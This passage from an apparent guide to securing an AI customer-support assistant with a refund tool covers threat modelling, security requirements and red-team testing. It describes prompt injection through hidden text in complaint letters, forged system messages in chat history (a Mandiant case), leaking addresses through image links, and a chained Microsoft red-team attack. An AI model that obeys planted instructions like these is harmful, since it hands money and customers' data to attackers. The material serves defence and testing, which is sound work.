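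A champion at the furniture shop could learn to notice a missing authorisation check within a few months. Learning to test the refund tool against a skilled attacker would take much longer, so the shop would still need a specialist for that. The shop should also tell the champion's colleagues which security tasks remain theirs, or they may leave everything to the champion, as Mink and colleagues warned.

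### Sharing a central review team

A central team reviews releases from many products. Each week it takes those next in the queue, reads their designs, tests them and sends the developers a list of fixes they must make. Reviewers can notice when a mistake recurs across products, and they don't depend on any one product manager. AWS requires such a review before every launch. It started the Guardians programme because its product teams were building more than the reviewers could check.

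Reviewers who know little about a product can also leave its developers with a list of objections and no idea how to meet them. *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions* (Beckers, Martin and Ozmore, 2019) quotes a product manager who compares security staff to "helicopter parents" who fly in, object loudly and fly off.

The queue is easier to predict. Suppose one reviewer covers several AI products that together make 12 releases a month. At two days each, the reviews need 24 days a month, but the reviewer has only 15. The reviewer finishes 7.5 reviews a month, so the queue grows by 4.5. After three months it contains 27 days of work, and product managers will be looking for ways to avoid review.

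Champions would help, but perhaps not enough. If they cut the reviewer's work by the 26.9% that AWS reports, the 12 reviews would still take about 17.5 days.

The reviewer can instead spend more time on risky releases and less on routine ones. If three risky releases get four days each and nine routine ones get a quarter of a day each, the total is

3 × 4 + 9 × 0.25 = 14.25 days.

This fits into the 15 days, and the risky releases get twice as much attention as before. But the plan has little room for a bad month. With r risky releases out of 12, the work takes

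4r + 0.25 × (12 − r) = 3 + 3.75r days,

which is more than 15 as soon as r reaches four. A fourth risky release brings the total to 18 days. Someone then has to delay a launch, find another reviewer or decide that the fourth release is routine after all, and the last of these is the easiest.

#### When someone sorts a release wrongly

As a hypothetical example, suppose a risky release has a 40% chance of containing a serious flaw. A four-day review finds such a flaw 80% of the time, and a quarter-day check finds it 10% of the time. If the company classifies the release as risky and gives it the full review, the chance that it launches with the flaw is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. If the company classifies it as routine and does only the quick check, the chance is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Treating a routine release as risky wastes 3.75 days. Treating a risky release as routine will usually be more dangerous,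 and the mistake may go unnoticed until an attacker finds the flaw.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. The endpoint CodeWall used to get into McKinsey's database recorded users' searches, which a product manager would probably have called routine. On the shop's platform, a one-line change to the database account could give the assistant access to every customer's orders, while a complete redesign of the product pages might not affect any private data.

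A few factual questions make the sorting more reliable:

- Does the release add an endpoint or change who can use one?
- Does it give the model a new tool, or let an existing tool do more?
- Will the model process text from a new source that outsiders can write to?
- Does it change a stored prompt, a database permission or the data used for training?

A single "yes" or "don't know" should make the release risky until a reviewer decides otherwise. Nobody whose deadline depends on the result should answer the questions. More than three releases a month may turn out to be risky, in which case the company needs more reviewing time and should not loosen the questions to fit the reviewer's calendar.

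The reviewer should also pick an occasional routine release at random and give it the full four-day review, because otherwise nobody will learn how often the sorting goes wrong. In the example, each check would take an extra 3.75 days. The plan leaves 0.75 of a day spare each month, enough for one check every five months, during which 45 routine releases would go out. The company could pay an outside tester to do more checks.

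### Contracting outside testers

Outside testers are the quickest way to get a skill that nobody in the company has. In the first week, the company and the testers agree on the scope, and the company prepares accounts and a copy of the platform. The testers might then attack it for one or two weeks and write their report the following week. The developers then need time to fix the problems, and the testers should return to confirm that the fixes work.

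The agreed scope can leave out the part that matters, as may have happened with the SQL injection in Lilli. The results also go out of date. If the shop gives its assistant a new tool a month after the test, the report won't cover it.

Buyers who lack security skills may struggle to choose a tester. They can ask a firm for an anonymized example of a flaw it found in a system where a model could call tools. A firm that can show only offensive replies from a chatbot has probably never tested anything like the refund tool. The shop could also ask for one of its developers to sit with the testers for a day, so that it keeps some of their knowledge after they leave.

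The furniture shop should contract out the 40 hours of prompt injection testing, since nobody on its staff can do it. The other 54 missing hours are work that its back-end developer and security engineer already know how to do. The developer needs 34 more hours, which a manager could find by postponing some features. The engineer needs the launch delayed by at least a week, plus time for repairs. More than half of the shop's gap is therefore a scheduling problem, which training or hiring would be slow to solve.

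### Whether training leads to fewer flaws

Several studies link security training to fewer or shorter-lived flaws in real products, but none proves the training was the cause. Most of the figures come from Veracode, which scans software for flaws and sells practical exercises called Security Labs.

SC Media's *Hands-on learning knocks two months off fixing broken code, says Veracode* reports that flaws lasted an average of 110 days at client organisations that had used hands-on training labs, compared with 170 days at the others. The trained organisations also produced about 25% fewer bugs per application after classes in Python and JavaScript. The improvement was smaller for Java and .NET and almost zero for PHP, while results for C++ got slightly worse. Organisations that buy training may also have more staff and stricter managers, which would help them fix flaws anyway.

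Later figures mostly concern how quickly teams fix flaws. Cyentia Institute's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) reports that trained teams fix half of their flaws 7.5 months sooner than untrained teams. Faster repair is valuable, but an attacker can still use a flaw that is present on launch day. In 2023, Veracode claimed a much smaller benefit for preventing new flaws, reporting that organisations that completed ten labs reduced their chance of introducing flaws in a given month by 1.8 percent. A 30% chance would fall to 29.5% if Veracode meant a relative reduction, or to 28.2% if it meant percentage points.

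In an independent study, *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training*, Šmarjov (2020) examined vulnerabilities that outside researchers had been paid to report to a technology company with operations in Estonia. He traced the reports to development projects and compared the projects by their use of a security checklist and by whether their leader had taken part in security training. Projects that used the checklist had fewer reports, lower average severity and smaller payments to researchers. Training alone had a significant effect only on how the reported flaws were distributed, but the checklist and training together did better than either one alone.

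The company introduced the checklist in 2018, so researchers may have had less time to find flaws in the projects that used it. Project leaders who fill in a 202-item checklist may also be unusually careful. Still, the result suggests that a company should give its developers something to use while they work, rather than rely on what they remember from a course.

The most detailed recent experiment used set tasks instead of real products. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) asked 12 developers to build parts of a user-management system with the help of GPT-5.2. Each developer completed one set of tasks before the training and a different set after it. Half started with one set and half with the other, in case one was easier. The training taught them to consider where in the software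 a protection belongs and to state security requirements in their prompts. Two of the researchers reviewed all 24 submissions by hand.

| Result | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed weaknesses | 162 | 111 | −31.5% |
| Weaknesses weighted by severity | 432 | 267 | −38.2% |
| Critical weaknesses | 24 | 5 | −79.2% |

Authorisation flaws fell by 53.3%, which is promising because such flaws let outsiders into several of the platforms described earlier. Weaknesses in session handling hardly changed.

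Practice may explain part of the improvement, because all the developers did their second set of tasks after practising on the first, and there was no untrained group for comparison. The researchers measured the effect straight after the course, when the developers remembered it best. Even then, the average submission contained about nine weaknesses, down from 13 or 14. Kharma and colleagues conclude that such training does not replace expert review. It would, however, make a review shorter for the shop.

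### Security staff who do not understand models

Any of the five options can supply someone who is excellent at ordinary security but has never examined a language model. Kumar and colleagues found earlier that few organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and analysts at the 2026 Black Hat security conference still described a shortage. *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA* (Villamil, 2026) reports that Jon Oltsik of theCUBE Research expects organisations to need penetration testers who can examine AI agents.

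A February 2026 study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, examined professionals' attitudes to the subject and a possible way to teach it. What the paper calls interviews with professionals were a ten-minute online survey of 12 people, recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni site. Nine had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so at least seven had done both.

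Five of the 12 had encountered a vulnerability in a machine-learning project. Seven kept up with new threats, mostly through social media and other online sources. None mentioned capture-the-flag exercises as a way to learn about attacks on models. When the researchers asked how companies could improve, respondents suggested hiring people to attack their systems, training machine-learning engineers and getting the two groups to work together.

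The researchers also report that a background in security was associated with greater concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not. This result is weak because they ran six comparisons on 12 people, and a standard correction for multiple tests would leave only one significant result, for education in privacy. Their measure of concern is also doubtful. They cite question 13, which in the printed questionnaire is about whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem". Unless the numbering is wrong, the answers have little to do with concern about attacks.

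For the second part, the researchers built two capture-the-flag puzzles and gave them to 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, ten of whom specialised in information security. Nearly all had tried such puzzles before. They had 15 minutes for each. In the first, they typed sentences into a small model that learned from each one, until it could sort six test sentences into the right categories with at least 80% confidence. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot with bad data so that it would mistake the shop's best-selling cookie for another product.

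Twelve students solved the first puzzle, and nobody solved the second. About half nevertheless thought that 15 minutes was long enough for it.

Afterwards, more students rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated, and students were more positive about using such puzzles to learn machine learning. Their interest in machine learning stayed the same, and their enthusiasm for using the puzzles to learn security fell slightly. The researchers asked about opinions and did not test knowledge, so the study does not show what the students learned. The only puzzle that most of them solved involved ordinary model training and no attack.

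The study illustrates the reverse gap. Nine of the students had learned about attacks on websites from earlier exercises, but only one had learned about attacks on models. Their experience was not enough for them to solve the poisoning puzzle, but they had only 15 minutes and the puzzle may have been unclear.

Security staff could learn more from an exercise on their own product. At the furniture shop, the security engineer and a machine-learning engineer could spend an afternoon planting instructions in complaint letters on a test copy of the platform. The security engineer might try one letter, see the assistant refuse the refund and record the attack as blocked. That is often reasonable for ordinary software, where the same input usually produces the same result, but a model's answers can vary, so the machine-learning engineer would suggest sending the letter many times. If the attack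 works on 5% of attempts, a single attempt will miss it 95% of the time, while 60 independent attempts will miss it only about 5% of the time.

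## Setting security requirements and modelling threats before building

The furniture shop's £200 refund limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt. Putting it in code would have been easy while the refund tool was still being designed. At that stage, a specialist can spend an afternoon helping a team work out who might attack its product and write down what the product must not do. Experiments suggest that writing down these requirements makes a large difference, even for precautions that every developer is supposed to know.

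### Asking developers for secure code

A website should never store passwords in readable form. Sites usually store a hash instead, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. Before hashing, the site adds a random string called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a day to write the registration code for a university social network. They told ten of the students to store passwords securely, and told the other ten that the study was about Java frameworks. None of the students in the second group protected the passwords. In the first group, seven added some protection and four scored six out of seven, which the researchers counted as industry best practice. Across this study and a follow-up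 with another 20 students, 12 of the 20 students told to store passwords securely protected them to some degree, and none of the other 20 did.

More than half of the students who handed in insecure code said they would have done better for a real employer. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 43 freelancers, hired by researchers posing as a start-up to finish a website's registration page. The main analysis excluded one who suspected a study. Of the 21 freelancers asked to store passwords securely, 13 hashed them in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not asked. The odds were about 6.6 times higher with the request, but the sample was so small that the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 37.

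Several freelancers thought it was the client's job to ask for secure password storage. One wrote, "I cannot find it in requirements." The researchers then sent 18 of the freelancers a short message asking for it, and 12 switched to hashing. The change typically took about three hours.

But the freelancers interpreted "securely" in very different ways. Of the 13 who hashed the passwords when the task asked for security, five scored six points, and another five scored one because they used MD5, an outdated hash, without a salt. Other freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. A good requirement therefore specifies what counts as secure.

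Writing a plan doesn't help much if it leaves security out. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, asked 138 developers to write password-storage code and had 61 of them write a specification first, without mentioning security. Those 61 averaged 1.03 out of seven, and the rest averaged 0.47. More than half of the specification writers still scored zero.

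### Asking coding agents

Many teams now leave the coding to AI agents, which also respond to explicit security requirements. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote specifications for 100 web applications, from single-purpose utilities to platforms with several user roles. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. These included parameterised queries, salted password hashing, secure cookies and checks that users can act only on their own records. Andročec then ran the same set of scanners on all 400 applications.

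| Measure | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex CLI | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| Outside packages declared per application | About 3 | About 6 |
| High-severity advisories for those packages, total (JavaScript only) | 198 | 344 |

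After adjusting for agent, programming language and task complexity, Andročec estimates that the paragraph cut findings by 35% (95% interval: 29% to 40%). The cut was about 40% for simpler applications and 26–30% for more complex ones, although the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

The paragraph also doubled the number of outside packages, which brought in more known vulnerabilities, although the number of advisories per package did not rise. Most of the extra advisories came from three packages for storing sessions, hashing passwords and connecting to a database. Twelve applications met the same requirements with alternative packages and had no high-severity advisories, whereas the 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a team could easily name the packages it wants.

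Agents also treated the requirements as a list of features to build. In 38 pairs of JavaScript applications whose specifications included no users or accounts, 36 of the applications built with the requirements paragraph in the prompt had a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it. A team should remove requirements that don't apply to its product before giving the list to an agent.

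#### Findings and exploitable flaws

Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of the findings. About half came from a passive scan, which examines a site's ordinary responses for problems such as missing security headers. A missing header is often harmless unless the site has another flaw. If a package uses a vulnerable tool only during installation, visitors to the site may be unable to reach it. Scanners also miss serious flaws. A scanner in its default configuration has no information about which customer owns an order, so it may report nothing when a page shows one customer's order to every other customer. An application with five findings can therefore be much more dangerous than one with twenty.

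The experiment also had no neutral paragraph of the same length for comparison, so some of the effect may come from the longer, more detailed prompt. The agents built every application from scratch. Andročec cites SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents added features to existing projects. Only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure, and hints about possible vulnerabilities did not help. A standard paragraph seems to work best when an agent is still choosing the defaults. The shop should include one when it starts a new service, but a change to its existing refund code still needs a reviewer.

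### Threat-modelling the support assistant

The team has to work out the risks of the shop's refund tool and complaint letters in a threat model, because no standard paragraph mentions them.

The best field evidence that threat modelling is worth a few hours comes from New York City's cyber defence agency. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught 25 of the agency's staff a threat-modelling method in a one-hour class, then spent an hour with each person applying it to their job. The participants proposed 147 different protective measures, 64% of which were new to the agency. Over the next 120 days, the measures the agency adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented five hijackings of privileged accounts. The study had no comparison group, and the participants were already professional network defenders. A product team would probably get less out of two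 hours on its own, so a specialist should take part.

The specialist might need roughly one hour to read the design, two to meet with the team, and one to check the written requirements. The shop should invite its product manager, a back-end developer, a web developer, a machine-learning engineer and someone from customer service to the meeting. With six weeks left before launch, it will have to make some of the resulting changes to parts it has already built.

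The team first draws how data moves through the product:

1. The browser sends the customer's question to the shop's server, together with the earlier messages in the chat.
2. The server fetches the customer's orders and letters from the database, and the system prompt from storage.
3. The server sends all of this to the AI company's model.
4. The model returns a reply or asks the server to call the refund tool.
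5. The refund tool sends money to a card, or the browser displays the reply.

Next, the team marks every place where an outsider can supply or alter the data. The question and the letters are fairly obvious, but the earlier messages are easy to overlook because they look like the shop's own records, even though they come back from the customer's browser. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a banking chatbot that Google's Mandiant team tested before release. The testers altered the chat history on its way back to the server and added fake system messages. The model treated them as genuine, and the testers were able to make unauthorised changes to accounts. The team should also mark the model's output as untrusted, since any of these inputs can influence it.

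The team then lists what an attacker might want, such as money, other customers' data, control of the assistant or free use of an expensive model. For each goal, it follows the arrows on the drawing and asks what would stop the attack at each step.

On the route from a letter to the refund tool, a customer hides an instruction in a letter, a clerk scans it, the server passes it to the model, and the model calls the tool. The only obstacle is the sentence about £200. While tracing this route, the developer notices that the limit applies to each refund separately. Someone who bought a £1,500 sofa could get all the money back in seven refunds of £200 and one of £100. Copying the rule into code as written would not prevent this.

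The person from customer service then mentions that clerks file letters by the order number at the top of the page, so a stranger who knows a customer's order number could get a letter into that customer's file. When the customer next opens the chat, the model reads the stranger's letter alongside the customer's address. In the letter, the stranger might instruct the model to add an image to its reply, with the address in the image's web link. If the chat page displays images, the browser sends the address to the stranger's server when it loads this one. A security specialist would know the image trick but probably not how the shop files its letters.

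Finally, the team chooses a control for each route, preferring controls that still work if the model does exactly what the attacker says. The team gives each control one owner. The table shows job titles, but the shop's own version should have people's names.

| Attacker's goal | Route | What stops it now | Control to build | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large refund on goods they keep | Hidden text in a letter, then the refund tool | A sentence in the system prompt | The tool checks the order's owner, its price and the total refunded | Back-end developer |
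| Another customer's orders | A question that gives their order number | Nothing | A database rule limits each session to one customer | Back-end developer |
| Another customer's address | A letter in their file, then an image link | Nothing | The chat page loads no outside images | Web developer |
| Control of one conversation | False messages in the chat history | Nothing | The server keeps its own history | Web developer |
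| Control of every conversation | An account that can edit the stored prompts | Nobody knows | The live site can read the prompts but not change them | Machine-learning engineer |
| Free use of the model | A script that sends thousands of messages | Nothing | A daily limit for each customer and a spending cap | Product manager |

The first control still lets a dishonest customer get up to £200 back on an order. The shop may accept this risk because the same customer could perhaps get as much by lying to a clerk. The product manager should record the decision in the threat model so that nobody later mistakes it for an oversight.

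### Designs that limit prompt injection

Some products can be designed so that planted text can do little harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs, all based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the language models of the time could offer reliable safety guarantees, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

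| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Ask for any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about their own document |
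| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text, and the model with tools handles the results only by label | Change the content behind a label |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that later processes the outside data | Change the data passing through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its final reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

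One of the paper's case studies is a customer-service chatbot for a furniture retailer, for which the paper proposes the action selector and context minimisation. However, the paper assumes that the chatbot looks things up only in the company's own documents. The shop's assistant also reads letters from customers, so it needs some way to keep that text from reaching the refund tool.

The shop could borrow from map-reduce and have a second model, with no tools, read each letter. This model may return only an order number, one of six types of fault, and whether the customer wants a refund. Ordinary code rejects any other output, and the main assistant receives these three fields but never the letter. Prompt injection through hidden text can still make the second model report that a sound chair is broken, but the customer could get the same result by lying in the visible text.

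The assistant could no longer discuss what a customer wrote about a rude delivery driver. The website can show customers their old letters without involving the model. The shop would lose more if it wanted the assistant to judge unusual complaints on their merits, because that requires reading the whole letter. In that case, a person should approve the refund.

### Requirements a product manager can test

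"The assistant must be secure" is useless as a requirement because no test can show that the product has failed it. A useful requirement describes something the product must do or refuse to do, and a test with a clear result. Three rows of the threat model might become:

1. **Refunds.** The refund tool pays only for orders that belong to the logged-in customer. It needs a manager's approval to take the total refunded on an order above £200, and it never refunds more than the customer paid. To test this, the product manager creates a customer with a £500 table and requests £150 twice. The tool should pay the first refund and hold the second. It should also refuse a refund on another test customer's order.
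2. **Orders.** During a customer's session, the assistant's database account can read only that customer's orders, whatever the query. The test uses one customer with three orders and another with five. A developer logs in as the first and asks the database, through the assistant's account, for every order. Three rows is a pass.
3. **Chat history.** The server uses its own record of the conversation and ignores earlier messages from the browser. A developer sends a question along with a forged message in which the assistant promises a free wardrobe. The forged message must not appear in the log of what the server sent to the model.

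For the first test, someone should send the requests directly to the refund tool as well as through the chat, because the model may refuse a request that the tool would have paid. The third test uses the log for a similar reason, because a model that ignores the forged message once may act on it another time. Daniels and Muneer also suggest protecting the history by signing it cryptographically, so that the server can detect changes. They recommend discarding any system message that comes from the user's side as well.

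The product manager can run all three tests in an afternoon with a developer's help and repeat them before each release. If a coding agent will write the refund tool, the first requirement belongs in its prompt too. Passing the tests shows that the controls exist and handle these cases, but a skilled attacker will try other attacks.

### Using published guidance

Published threat lists are most useful after the team has drafted its own threat model, when it can check them for threats it missed. A team that starts with a list may just copy the headings.

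OWASP's list for language-model applications is the easiest place to start. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition starts with prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and excessive agency. Next come risks from outside components, poisoned data or models, and uncontrolled use of resources. The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the embeddings used for retrieval, and careless handling of the model's output. The shop's table covers several of these but has no row for misinformation. Even with no attacker involved, the assistant might wrongly tell a customer that a wardrobe is safe without a wall fixing.

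The order of the list is a poor guide to how often things go wrong. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the list ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says fewer clean cases reach public databases because teams work hard to stop prompt injection. That is plausible, but companies may also fail to notice these attacks or keep quiet about them. For the shop, the size of the possible loss is a better reason to put the refund tool first. OWASP's main advice, much like David C's, is to assume that prompt injection will succeed and to limit what the model can do.

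If a product's model can use tools, the team should also check the product against the separate list for agents that OWASP (2025) published in December. Two of its entries, as named in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, are relevant to the assistant. "Memory & Context Poisoning" would become important if the assistant started to remember customers between chats, since one planted instruction could then affect many later conversations. "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" applies to refunds above £200. If the manager sees only the assistant's summary, a planted letter could shape that summary and get the refund approved, so the manager should also see the order and the letter.

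MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS can help when a team knows what an attacker wants but can't think how they might get it. *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, shows how to use the older catalogue for this by identifying the critical components, deciding which threats to them matter most, and then choosing protections. The same steps work with ATLAS. Both catalogues are too long to read through in a two-hour session, so the specialist should pick out the relevant techniques beforehand.

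NIST's 2024 secure-development profile for generative AI adds AI-specific organisational practices to NIST's general framework for secure software development. It addresses companies that produce models, companies that build systems around them, and companies that buy those systems. The shop builds a system around a rented model, so it can skip most of the advice on training. It could draw on the profile for questions to ask the AI company, such as how the company protects the model from tampering and how it would tell customers about a vulnerability.

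A small team can start with a risk in the 2026 OWASP list that applies to its product and follow the references from there, rather than work through all four documents separately. The list includes references to NIST's guidance, ATLAS and the agent list (OWASP, 2026).

### The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The law will also require some products to be secure. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, these systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protections must address data and model poisoning, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

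The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. For uses such as recruitment, education and credit assessment, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

A furniture shop's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk. A model that decides which customers may pay in instalments, however, might well count as credit assessment. Being outside the EU would not necessarily exempt the shop, because the Act also covers foreign companies that place AI on the EU market (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The postponement does not affect data-protection law, which already requires appropriate security for customers' personal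 data in the EU and the UK.

A team can't turn Article 15 directly into a test, because "appropriate" depends on the system's risks and circumstances. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provision. A company that expects the Act to apply should keep its threat model, test results and reasons for accepting any remaining risk. These records would let it explain why it considered its protections appropriate, though they would not prove compliance. A design started now may still be in use in December 2027, when changing it will cost more.

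### What a checklist misses

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a checklist helps reviewers find security flaws. They asked 150 participants, most of them professional developers, to review a piece of code with two planted vulnerabilities. One group got no special instructions, and a second was told to look for security problems. Two more groups got that instruction plus a checklist, which was a general one based on OWASP's for one group and a short one written for that code and its flaws for the other. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement.

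A checklist did seem to help in Šmarjov's study, where developers used it while writing code and it could remind them to add a protection. The reviewers in the experiment instead had to recognise a mistake in someone else's work. The shop should tell its reviewers to look for security flaws rather than rely on a checklist.

A general checklist also can't include facts that only the shop's staff know. The team could truthfully answer yes to "Does the application enforce limits on transactions?" about a refund tool that pays £200 eight times. No general checklist covers whether clerks file letters by an order number that a stranger could copy. The team found both problems by following a particular letter through its own system.

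Checklists also go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose the shop gives the assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses. Every answer on the old checklist may still be correct, but an attacker who could previously get at most £200 might now redirect another customer's sofa to his own address. The team needs to add the new tool to the drawing and trace the routes again before building it.

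## Testing as an attacker would and deciding whether to launch

A threat model lists the attacks a team thought of. A test before launch shows which of them work on the platform the team built, and it usually finds others. The furniture shop's back-end developer, its security engineer and the contractors it hired for prompt injection test its platform, working from the shop's threat model.

### Agreeing on scope and permission

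Attacking a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so the testers need written permission first. The shop can give it for its own server and database, but not for the AI company's model or the hosting company's machines. Someone has to check both companies' rules on testing and ask them about anything unclear.

For a shop this size, the agreement can be a page or two. It lists the test dates, the accounts the testers get and the parts of the system they may attack. Those parts should include the refund tool, the stored prompts and the whole route a letter takes from the post room to the model. The agreement also includes an emergency phone number and instructions for what to do if the testers come across a real customer's data.

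Testers also need goals, such as getting a refund for a sofa without returning it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team at Microsoft had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024, choose goals based on what a system can do and where people will use it. A larger model may understand instructions in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but a small model may not, so attacking a small model that way could waste time. The same model is far more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story.

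The testers work on a copy of the platform. Before starting, they try to reach the live payment system from the copy, the kind of check that Anthropic and Irregular left out. The developer also compares the copy's database permissions with those of the live site, because a good result on the copy means little if the live site has different settings.

### Conventional flaws first

The testers start with logins, permissions and database queries. These tests give nearly the same result every time, and they show how much harm a manipulated model could do.

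Old components need testing too. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI product that processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file and get the server to send requests to internal systems that outsiders couldn't reach. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, had nothing to do with the model. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The shop faces a similar risk from the program that turns scanned letters into text, because it opens files from strangers all day.

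The banking chatbot Mandiant tested had conventional flaws in addition to its editable chat history. Daniels and Muneer report that an exposed API endpoint allowed SQL injection and gave the testers remote control of the database server.

### The model's behaviour

Next, the testers attack the model with planted letters, forged messages and direct requests, repeating each attack many times. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times. The team's free tool, PyRIT, can write variations on an attack, send them and score the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to choose the risks and judge answers in specialist fields such as medicine.

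For every simulated attack, the shop's testers record whether the model tried to make an improper refund and whether the refund tool paid it. Suppose the model tries in 12 of 200 attacks and the tool rejects all 12. The shop has lost no money, but the model has failed 6% of the time. If the report listed only the refunds paid, readers wouldn't know that only the tool's check had prevented the losses.

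The tests should include customers who mean no harm. An angry customer might write "refund the full price today", and the model might treat the sentence as an order. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

The language of an attack can also matter. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models their final training only in English, and their resistance to attacks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft didn't know whether this would hold for languages with less training data, so a company should test in any such language its customers write in, such as Welsh.

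### Combining the two

Some of the worst findings come from combining flaws. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script using those functions, and running the script sent out private user data. Someone who checked each step separately could have rated them all as minor.

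On the shop's platform, the testers might notice that a delivery-tracking page reveals order numbers. Clerks file letters by order number, so a stranger could use this seemingly harmless detail to plant text in another customer's chat. The shop can stop the attack by blocking any one of these steps. Removing order numbers from the tracking page is probably the easiest fix, and keeping the letters away from the main model is the strongest.

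The testers should also try every route to the same action. If refunds can go through the chat, a staff page and an overnight program, a limit on the chat alone leaves the other two open. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) found overlapping routes of this kind in 152 of 157 open-source agent projects.

### Reporting, fixing and retesting

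Microsoft's team describes each attack by the system, the attacker, the steps, the weakness and the impact. An entry in the shop's report might describe how a stranger hid instructions in a letter, the assistant followed them, and a customer's address leaked from the site. The shop should also record who is responsible for the repair and when it is due. If the testers discover something urgent, such as a flaw that lets anyone read every order, they should phone the developer the same day instead of waiting for the final report.

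Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track red-team findings, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems. They argue that red teaming without this follow-up is only for show. They don't expect an organisation to fix every risk, but they think it should know which ones it is accepting.

At Microsoft, the red team only finds flaws, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. For the Phi-3 models, the company ran repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. Repeated rounds help because a repair can create a new flaw or stop only the exact attack that the testers reported. If the shop's developer blocks outside images in the chat page, the testers should repeat the original attack and then try variations, such as a link that the customer has to click.

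The developer should add an automated test for each repaired flaw. Dai and colleagues recommend tests that fail when someone removes the control. The developer can check this by switching off the refund limit on the test copy and confirming that the test fails.

### How many agent projects test for attacks

Few agent projects have tests for prompt injection. Dai and colleagues reviewed the public code, settings and documentation of their 157 projects as they stood in May 2026. Each had at least 100 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like.

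| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-style tests | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests for prompt injection or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

In 45 projects, text from an untrusted source could influence a sensitive action, so they needed tests for such attacks. Dai and colleagues report that 97.8% of these projects (44 of 45) had none.

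The counts show whether a project contains a test, not how good the test is. Some developers may test privately, so more than eight projects may have faced such attacks. The researchers used a language model to help find material and checked the results by hand, but did not measure how often two reviewers agreed. The sample overrepresents coding agents and omits closed commercial products. Still, the difference between 95 and 8 is too large for these problems to explain easily. Many developers write security tests, but hardly any publish tests of what happens when an attacker's text reaches the model.

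### Estimating how many flaws remain

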